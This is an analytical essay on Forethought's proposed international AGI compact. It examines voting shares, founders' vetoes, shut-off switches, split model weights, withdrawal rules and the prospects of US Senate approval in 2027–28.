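Five of the founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is even more important, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. China and Taiwan could buy into the project later.

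The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI, and would own the resulting models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise carry out. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

The draft treaty limits training outside the project to 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a computer performs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the limit is about fifty times higher. A company could exceed the limit if the project approved and overseers could check that the new model would not do much to automate AI research.

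Countries that stayed outside the project but respected the limit would be "in good standing". They would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut all other countries off from AI-related trade.

| Clause | Where it appears | Sovereignty cost | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to pay for the project | Both parts | Duty | IMF quotas |
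| No outside training above the limit without approval | Both parts | Duty | Intelsat's early ban on rival systems |
| Oversight of approved outside training | Draft treaty | Foreign inspection | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Half the computing power in allied countries | Both parts | Duty | American bombers on British airfields |
| Profits and access for countries in good standing | Both parts | Duty | Law of the Sea payments |
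| No AI trade with other outsiders | Both parts | Duty | Chemical Weapons Convention's trade limits |
| Decisions by weighted vote | Both parts | Outside body's decisions | Intelsat |
| Six of nine founders must agree to major decisions | Summary | Allied veto | Quebec Agreement |
| Shut-off switches open to all founders | Summary | Allied veto | Quebec Agreement |
| Model weights split among founders | Summary | Allied veto | Quebec Agreement's rule on sharing secrets |
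| Permanent terms to follow | Draft treaty | Duty | Intelsat's 1964 agreement |

The draft treaty contains none of the three clauses that would give allies a veto. Most of the other clauses have a precedent that Congress or the Senate approved, but the precedents usually required the United States to give up less. When the United States promised not to support rivals to Intelsat, the satellite business had hardly begun. A limit on training would restrict companies that already lead a huge industry.

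### How the votes add up

Each percentage point of the project's equity would carry one vote, unless a company or private person owns it. The United States would hold 52 points, and the other eight founders would share 15. Another 10 points would be for countries in good standing, and the project would sell the remaining 23 in stages to new members.

The 52 American points are enough to decide ordinary questions, but major decisions need two thirds of the votes. The other members could never pass a major decision against American wishes, because together they would have at most 48 points. It is harder to say when the United States could pass one without them.

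If the other countries entitled to vote hold x points, the American share is 52 / (52 + x). This is at least two thirds when x is 26 or less.

| Who votes with the United States | Points held by others | American share | Can it pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other founders | 15 | 77.6% | Yes |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 25 | 67.5% | Yes, just |
| Founders and new member countries that bought all 23 points | 38 | 57.8% | No |
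| All of these | 48 | 52.0% | No |

The draft treaty promises influence over decisions only to members, so countries in good standing probably would not vote. In that case, other governments would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 points before the United States needed a partner. Every point a company bought would make this less likely. Even if governments held all 48 points, the United States would need fewer than 15 of them, and it could get those from new members without persuading any founder.

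The treaty text therefore offers allies less than Intelsat's first agreement, under which the United States always needed some allied support on major questions.

### What the six-of-nine rule changes

Under the summary, major decisions also need the consent of six of the nine founders, with the United States counting as one country whatever its share of the equity. The Five Eyes countries would be one founder short of meeting this test on their own. The four chip-producing founders could block a major decision if they all withheld consent, and so could Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

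This matters because the draft treaty's list of major decisions is long. It includes choosing the company, deploying each model, releasing model weights, amending the treaty and enforcing its rules. It also includes limits on the values the builders may train into a model, which should stop a model from being loyal to one country or person.

Without the founders' rule, the United States could at first do all of this alone, and could even amend the treaty to remove the benefits that had persuaded its allies to join. With the rule, it could not deploy a new model until five allied governments agreed. The draft has no exception for defence, so this requirement might extend to military use. The allies' veto would then cover much more than the one in the Quebec Agreement, which applied to a single weapon.

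A rule about deployment would also apply often, because AI companies release new models every few months or faster. This makes it hard to describe the rule as influence over only a few decisions. Negotiators could limit it to the first use of a much more capable model, or exempt routine updates.

The rule would still leave the United States with a lot of freedom. The list of major decisions does not include approving an outside training run or changing the 10²⁷ limit. The United States could apparently do both with its own votes alone, so it could exempt its own companies from a ban that its allies had to obey. Enforcement is on the list, so the United States could veto any action against itself.

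What the United States is being asked to accept therefore depends on one sentence in the summary. Under the draft treaty, Washington would take on duties that it could mostly rewrite, whereas under the founders' rule it would need foreign consent to use the most valuable product of a project on which it had spent more than anyone else. Senators asked to support "the Forethought plan" could reasonably take it to mean either.

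### Switches and split weights

Votes would not protect the allies if the United States took over the data centres once AGI existed. Forethought therefore proposes shut-off switches that the leaders of every founding country can reach. If any one of them could use a switch alone, New Zealand could stop a project that six founders had voted to continue. In a footnote, Forethought concedes that Washington might refuse, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

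*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a more flexible arrangement. Each participating country would hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages to the data centres, which would keep running as long as messages from at least N countries arrived. With nine countries and N set at four, six would have to stop sending messages to shut the data centres down. With N set at nine, any one country could do it. Governments could negotiate how many allies a shutdown would require.

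The other safeguard concerns the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would take the agreement of two thirds of the founders. A standard method called Shamir's secret sharing can do this by hiding the decryption key k in a polynomial:

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

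The other coefficients are random, and each founder receives one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore k, but five give no information about k.

This rule counts countries, not their votes, so six of the eight allies could unlock the model without the United States. Releasing the weights would still break the voting rules, but the encryption would not prevent it. This is the only part of the proposal that would let allies act against Washington's wishes as well as block them, and American negotiators would surely object. They could solve the problem by requiring the American key share to unlock the model.

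Splitting the weights would mainly protect models in storage. A data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and half the computing power would be in the United States, so the split would help the allies less than it seems.

### A treaty with no exit clause

The draft treaty is an interim arrangement. Members would agree on permanent terms within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. The draft has no withdrawal clause.

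*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) quotes the usual rule for treaties that don't mention withdrawal: a country may withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. The United States might therefore have no clear legal right to leave for almost two decades. This looks more like an omission than a demand, since drafters could fix it with one sentence.

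The harder choice is how easy to make withdrawal. For agreements that limit AI development, Finke recommends a fixed term, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. That period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If it were much longer, an outsider could build a data centre and catch up while the members were still bound. But allies that had given up their own projects would have only four months to prepare for an American departure.

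### Why Washington might accept

Forethought argues that the compact would let the United States lock in its lead, because the country would largely control the only project allowed to build AGI. Allies would also share the cost, saving the United States a large sum, though it would still pay for most of the project. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If countries in good standing received their equity free and everyone else paid the same price per point, the United States would pay about $578 billion of that and the other eight founders about $167 billion between them. If only the founders paid, the American share would rise to about $776 billion.

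The supply of chips is a better reason. ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that are essential to chip factories, and Japan and South Korea are also important suppliers. These countries could promise to supply the project first and to refuse sales to countries outside it. But TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, is in Taiwan, so the founders could not make this promise on its behalf.

The project might also attract foreign researchers who would not help the United States dominate the world alone, and American researchers who would hesitate to work on a purely national project. Forethought adds that allied oversight would make it harder for any one actor to abuse AGI. That argument may appeal more to Congress than to a president, because the oversight would limit the president's power.

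Allies could also apply pressure. Forethought's list of possible threats runs from withholding chip-making machines, or selling them to China, to cyberattacks and even war. Forethought considers many of these unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they think they are about to lose all their power. Belfield is more cautious. Allies could build a rival project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap French or Scandinavian energy, but Japan and South Korea depend on American protection against China, and Belfield thinks such a project would be very much the allies' second choice. In the case of Intelsat, according to Forethought, European governments considered threatening to build their own satellite system but found that they lacked the technology, though allies have a stronger position in chips than they had in satellites.

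How much Washington would concede depends partly on what its leaders expect from AI. Forethought thinks those leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet than to take seriously an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. It also thinks that leaders who did take an intelligence explosion seriously would be more willing to create an international project. This second claim is doubtful, because although such leaders would fear their allies' reactions more, they would also place a much higher value on sole control.

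### Delay, secrecy and the companies

Forethought accepts that a project with many governments could become bureaucratic, fall behind competitors, and leak more secrets than a national one. Belfield also worries about espionage, and would put all the computing clusters in the United States under the protection of its security agencies. Forethought's plan to place half the clusters abroad gives allies a physical safeguard but also gives spies more targets.

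A single project would also reduce competition and could concentrate power in whoever ran it. Forethought prefers an allied project to a purely American government one, partly because several democracies would watch one another. It is less sure that an allied project would be better than regulated private companies.

American AI companies would probably object most, because under the compact they could become contractors building models that an international body would own. Bostrom doubts that such work would appeal to firms that can pursue AGI on their own. He adds that treaties are slow to negotiate and that many governments would struggle to raise the money.

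### Lighter and heavier designs

Bostrom would avoid most of these difficulties by letting foreigners buy shares in American AGI companies. Governments, pension funds and private investors could take part, perhaps with a 20 percent limit for any one country. The United States would keep its power to regulate the companies and ban unsafe products. In return, it would promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell.

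The United States would give up little sovereignty by letting allies own shares in an AGI company, and Bostrom points out that the present system already resembles this arrangement. But the shares would give allies a say only in the company, not in the US government's decisions. If the government stopped the company from exporting its best models, allies would still own their shares but might not be able to use the technology.

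Belfield proposes a partnership between governments and companies, modelled partly on the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that pay more get better terms. The United States would make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies, who could complain or leave. Belfield also proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national rules and eventually help inspect data centres. The partnership's consultation terms resemble Truman's promise to consult Attlee about the atomic bomb, and the agency's inspections would resemble those in the chemical weapons treaty. Belfield ranks an allied project above private and purely national ones for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but last for feasibility.

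The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers fear that AI far smarter than people would cause human extinction, proposes much heavier obligations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Forethought's limit. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in writing. Within 120 days, governments would have to move any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into a monitored site.

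| | Bostrom | Belfield | Forethought | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Companies, under American law | The United States, after consultation | The United States, with founders' consent on major questions in the summary | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Main duty | Leave foreign investors' property alone | Share costs and some access | Keep large training runs inside the project | Stop advancing AI |
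| Inspection | None required | By an international agency | Of approved outside runs | Inspectors at data centres |
| Foreign veto | None, unless the companies add switches | None | Any four founders, in the summary | China |

A country that left the agreement would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. As a last resort, other members could sabotage or bomb facilities they believed to be building superintelligence, and the draft does not exempt American facilities. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would require consensus between the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory.

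Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI and that the political will for it does not exist. They think leaders who believed there was even a 10 percent chance of extinction would accept that loss. Their proposal would also put the same limits on China as on the United States, which none of the allied designs would do unless China chose to join.

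## Whether such a compact could be approved and would last

The chemical weapons treaty met all five conditions that recur among the agreements Congress approved. Forethought's compact would clearly meet only one, American control over the most important decisions. It would no longer meet that condition if six of the nine founders had to agree to major decisions, a rule that appears in Forethought's summary but not in its draft treaty.

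| Condition | Without the six-of-nine rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing would soon cost the United States something | No, because American companies already lead | No, for the same reason |
| Opposition leaders or known sceptics help to write the terms | Depends on the president | Depends on the president |
| The president gives them much of what they ask for | Depends on the president | Harder, because many would ask him to drop the rule |
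| American officials control the decisions legislators care about most | Yes, at first | No, because five allies would have to agree before the project deployed a model |
| The people who would live with the agreement support it | AI companies probably against, military unclear | AI companies and military probably against |

Forethought expects the project to begin with advocacy inside the United States and a coalition of other democracies. The coalition would then make a deal with Washington. The plan gives senators no part in the talks, but a president could easily invite some, as Franklin Roosevelt did in 1945. With good preparation, the version without the rule could therefore meet three conditions.

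The allied coalition could press the Senate to approve the compact by announcing that, after a certain date, Dutch chip-making machines would go only to members of the project. Senators would then face a deadline like the one that helped the chemical weapons treaty win approval in 1997. The threat would be risky, because Japan and South Korea rely on American protection and senators might resent the pressure.

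Opposition from AI companies would be harder to overcome. Unlike the chemical manufacturers of 1997, AI companies would lose more if the United States joined than if it stayed out, because they could no longer train their best models freely. The project's contracts might win over one or two of them, but the others would still have reason to lobby against joining.

Dropping the six-of-nine rule would make the compact easier to get through Congress but much less attractive to the other eight founders, because the United States could at first outvote them on everything.

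### The Senate from January 2027

Democrats gained nine Senate seats in November 2026 and won the House. Their Senate caucus will have 56 members in the next Congress (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*), which leaves 44 Republicans. Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president until January 2029.

| Action | Senate votes needed | Republicans needed if the whole Democratic caucus votes yes | Democrats needed if every Republican votes yes |
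|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a treaty, with all 100 senators present | 67 | 11 | 23 |
| Pass a law despite a filibuster | 60 | 4 | 16 |
| Pass a law without a filibuster | 51, or 50 plus the vice president | 0 | 6, plus the vice president |
| Override a veto (two thirds of the House must agree too) | 67 | 11 | 23 |

The eleven Republicans needed would be a quarter of their party's senators. About 31 percent of Republican senators supported New START in 2010, and about 17 percent of those voting supported the Disabilities Convention two years later. If every Democrat voted for it, a treaty would pass with New START's level of Republican support but fail with the Disabilities Convention's.

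Some Democrats might vote against the treaty. *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) points out that several of the new senators are moderates from Republican-leaning states such as Kansas and Texas. If four Democrats voted no, the treaty would need 15 Republican votes, two more than New START got.

The filibuster will probably survive for now. Chuck Schumer, whom Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, has not committed to keeping or ending it. Mesa expects the question to wait until after the 2028 election, because Trump could veto most Democratic bills anyway. Budget bills can already pass without facing a filibuster, but strict rules limit what they can contain. Congress might be able to use one to fund a compact, but probably not to ban training outside the compact.

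Letting bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority is a smaller change that could help. Senators Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, have proposed it. Their plan needs 67 votes, and they want the Senate to vote on it before Daines retires in January.

A compact in 2027 or 2028 also needs Trump's support, because the president can withhold a treaty or veto a law. If he gave it, many Republicans would probably follow, and finding 16 Democrats for a law or 23 for a treaty might be harder.

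These years are favourable for the compact according to two of the findings on treaties in general. Kelley and Pevehouse found that presidents send treaties to the Senate sooner when their party is weak in Congress, and that the Senate approves more treaties in presidential election years. But Schumer will decide what reaches the floor, and he has planned his first 100 days around health care, tariffs and other domestic subjects.

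### Senators and AI diplomacy in late 2026

On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Washington, 17 senators urged him to negotiate a formal agreement with China on advanced AI. They wanted standards for development and testing, human control over autonomous systems, and technical ways to check compliance, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They also asked him to consider a mutual pause. All 17 were Democrats, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

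The letter is good evidence that many Democrats would accept international limits on AI. It is weaker evidence that they would accept an allied compact, which would not bind China, America's main competitor. The senators did write that American safety and leadership would require cooperation "with many countries", but they wanted to start with China.

Republicans were more divided than Trump's statements suggest. After he called the dangers of AI a "hoax", more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously (Raw Story, *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk*, 2026). Todd Young of Indiana pressed the White House for more oversight and warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and electric grids (Gold, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*, 2026). Josh Hawley of Missouri joined the Democrat Richard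 Blumenthal in demanding a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

Lawmakers can worry about AI without being willing to share control of it with other countries. Other Republicans questioned why AI companies were issuing such alarming warnings (Prior, *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts*, 2026). Daines praised Trump for working constructively with Xi but said it was "very important that we continue to lead" (IANS, *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*, 2026). At a congressional hearing in June, members of both parties supported keeping the American lead over China (Quaggin, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, 2026). That shared goal would make a compact easier to approve if it secured American control and harder to approve if it gave allies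 a veto.

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejects any global scheme to control AI, according to Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*. In November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Yet his administration has also been making smaller arrangements with individual governments:

- At the September summit the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count.
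- After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.
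- The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the General Assembly a few hours after Trump spoke that Britain was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure. He gave no details.

Burnham also wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. None of these would give Britain a vote on what American companies or the American government do with AI.

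None of the four initiatives appears to be legally binding. The two understandings with China look like political commitments, Britain's partnership with the United States was still under development, and the Manchester Compact was only an aim. Trump's officials seem willing to discuss AI with other governments one at a time, but so far on subjects that have barely limited US freedom of action.

### The best cases for and against approval

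The compact's best chance of approval would probably come after a shock. Forethought wrote its plan partly in case an event suddenly changed political opinion, as the Second World War seems to have done before the Senate voted on the UN Charter. A disaster caused by AI, or clear signs that AI was rapidly improving itself, might have a similar effect.

If Trump then backed the version without the six-of-nine rule, he could present it as a way to lock in the American lead, secure the supply of chips and make allies pay part of the bill. A Republican president would have an advantage, since all nine major arms control agreements that Republican presidents signed with Moscow won approval. If he chose an ordinary law and kept his party together, he would need 16 Democrats. He could seek them among the 17 who signed the September letter, and offer them safety testing and reports to Congress in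 return.

Opponents could answer that the United States would be giving up freedom of action to bind countries that are not its main competitors. Finke cites an estimate that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If allies delayed an important deployment by seven months, they could erase that lead. Forethought hopes that larger training runs and a ban on AI trade with uncooperative countries would widen the lead, but the United States could attempt much of that without giving other countries a vote.

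The two parties might also object to the compact for opposite reasons. Without the six-of-nine rule, a president would control most of the votes in the only project allowed to build AGI, and many Democrats would be reluctant to give Trump that power. They might demand a stronger check by the allies, which would lose Republican support. A similar split over terms kept the United States out of the League of Nations. Opponents could act before seeing the text, because 34 senators could promise to vote against a treaty, as 34 did with the Law of the Sea Convention in 2012.

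Based on the evidence in late 2026, the case against approval is much stronger than the case for it. The president opposes global control of AI, and refusing a compact would not harm the United States in any way voters could see. Both could change quickly if AI keeps advancing at its recent pace.

### Four routes to an AGI compact

| Route | Likelihood in 2027–28 | Legal force | Value to allies |
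|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Very low: it needs 67 senators and then a law as well | Binds the United States internationally, but needs a law to pay for the project and probably to control companies | High on paper, but a president could probably leave alone |
| Ordinary law authorising an agreement | Low: it needs 60 senators, the House and the president | Binds the United States internationally and companies at home | Highest, because one law could cover money, training limits and withdrawal |
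| Sole executive agreement | Moderate, for narrow promises | Binds the United States internationally, but only on matters the president already controls | Modest, because the next president could leave |
| Political commitment | High | None | Low, though it could start quickly |

An ordinary law is the best route for most of the compact, since Congress would have to pass one even if the Senate approved a treaty. Congress could pass it before the talks, as it did with Intelsat, and set limits on what the president may offer.

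A president acting alone could do much less. He could promise to consult allies before the armed forces used a new model, or to approve chip exports to allies, since existing law leaves many such decisions to him. He could not create a lasting ban on training by private companies just by promising one to Britain.

Allies have reason to distrust promises that rest on one president. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote. Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. Finke notes that no other country has used the agreement's withdrawal clause.

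Still, a political commitment could be a useful first step if allies didn't have to give up anything they would struggle to rebuild. For example, they could share test results or report serious incidents. If they ended their own frontier training in return for a non-binding promise, they would repeat Britain's mistake of 1943, with even less legal protection.

### How presidents leave treaties

The Senate's consent to a treaty is hard to get, but it does little to stop a president from withdrawing later. In 1972 the Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". George W. Bush withdrew in 2002 without asking the Senate. Finke quotes Bush's complaint that the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways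 to protect our people", and a president who wanted to escape limits on AI could make the same argument.

In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court had a chance to settle who may end a treaty. Jimmy Carter had given Taiwan a year's notice that the United States would end their mutual defence treaty, as the treaty allowed. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A trial judge ruled that Carter needed the consent of two thirds of the Senate or majorities in both houses, but an appeals court disagreed.

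The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices thought it raised a political question that courts should not answer. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought it was too early for a court to step in, because Congress had not formally opposed Carter. The treaty ended on schedule.

In January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate had approved in 1992. He did not ask for the Senate's consent either. The convention allows withdrawal with a year's notice, so this was another case of a president using an exit that the agreement provided.

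Congress could protect an AGI compact better than it protected these treaties. It could copy the 2023 law that bars a president from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. That requirement is close to the test proposed by the judge in Goldwater's case. Powell's objection would no longer apply, because a president who tried to leave would be openly defying Congress. Congress could also specify in the law who may sue, as a clause it dropped from the NATO law would have done.

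Congress could add one more protection by writing the training limit into ordinary law. If that law did not depend on American membership in the compact, the limit would remain in force after a withdrawal until Congress repealed it. A president could still choose not to enforce it, and might do so without formally leaving the compact.

### Withdrawal after AGI exists

Forethought's draft contains no withdrawal clause, and a government that wanted to leave would struggle to find legal grounds. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes lets a country leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. The arrival of AGI would hardly qualify, because the compact exists to prepare for it. Finke thinks a more likely ground would be that an outsider had gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

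A legal bar on withdrawal may do little to stop a country that has decided to leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Many other members refused to recognise it, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Drafters could at least make the timing of an exit less dangerous. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an agreement to limit AI development, which is shorter than the notice in roughly seven out of ten agreements in a sample of 86. Under the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, a member that is at war when its notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. An AGI compact could keep a member bound until a training run finishes, or until inspectors have secured that member's share of the project's computers. The United States might want such a rule too, since half of those computers would be on allied soil.

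The deeper problem is that AGI would change what the United States stood to gain by leaving. Suppose AGI is worth V, and the United States keeps a share s of that value as long as it stays in the compact. If it seized the project it would get all of V, but the allies could impose a cost C in return. Staying would then pay only if:

sV ≥ V − C, which means C ≥ (1 − s)V

With the American share at 52 percent, the allies would have to threaten a loss of at least 48 percent of V, the value of AGI. That is $4.8 trillion if AGI is worth $10 trillion, and $48 trillion if it is worth $100 trillion. The harm allies could do by closing their markets or withholding chip-making machines would probably not grow in proportion to V, and might even shrink if AGI helped the United States make the machines itself. Finke adds that a good reputation is worth more if countries with advanced AI and countries without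 it keep gaining from trade with each other, and that nobody knows whether they would.

Shut-off switches work differently because they can destroy the project's value, V. If a switch has a probability p of doing so after a takeover, the United States could expect to keep (1 − p)V by leaving. It would do better to stay when p is at least 48 percent, however valuable AGI turns out to be.

This model is crude because it treats a share of the equity as a share of everything AGI would bring, and it leaves out law, friendship and the fear of war. But it suggests that voting rules and withdrawal clauses would protect allies mainly before AGI exists, and that afterwards the allies would need a physical safeguard.

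Forethought's fallback, in which each ally can destroy only the chips it owns, would be a weaker deterrent. If the allies destroyed the half of the computing power that is on their territory, the United States would keep the other half. If value were proportional to computing power, leaving would be worth 50 percent of V to the United States and staying 52 percent, so the threat would barely discourage it from leaving. In practice, leaving might be worth more than that, because half the computers might be enough to run AGI and build more.

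The timetable also favours Washington. Intelsat's members negotiated its permanent terms when other countries were catching up in satellites, so the allies gained votes. Under Forethought's draft, members could put off settling the permanent terms until five years after AGI arrives, when the American lead might be larger than ever. The allies would have more bargaining power if they settled those terms at the start, while the United States still needed their chip-making machines and money.
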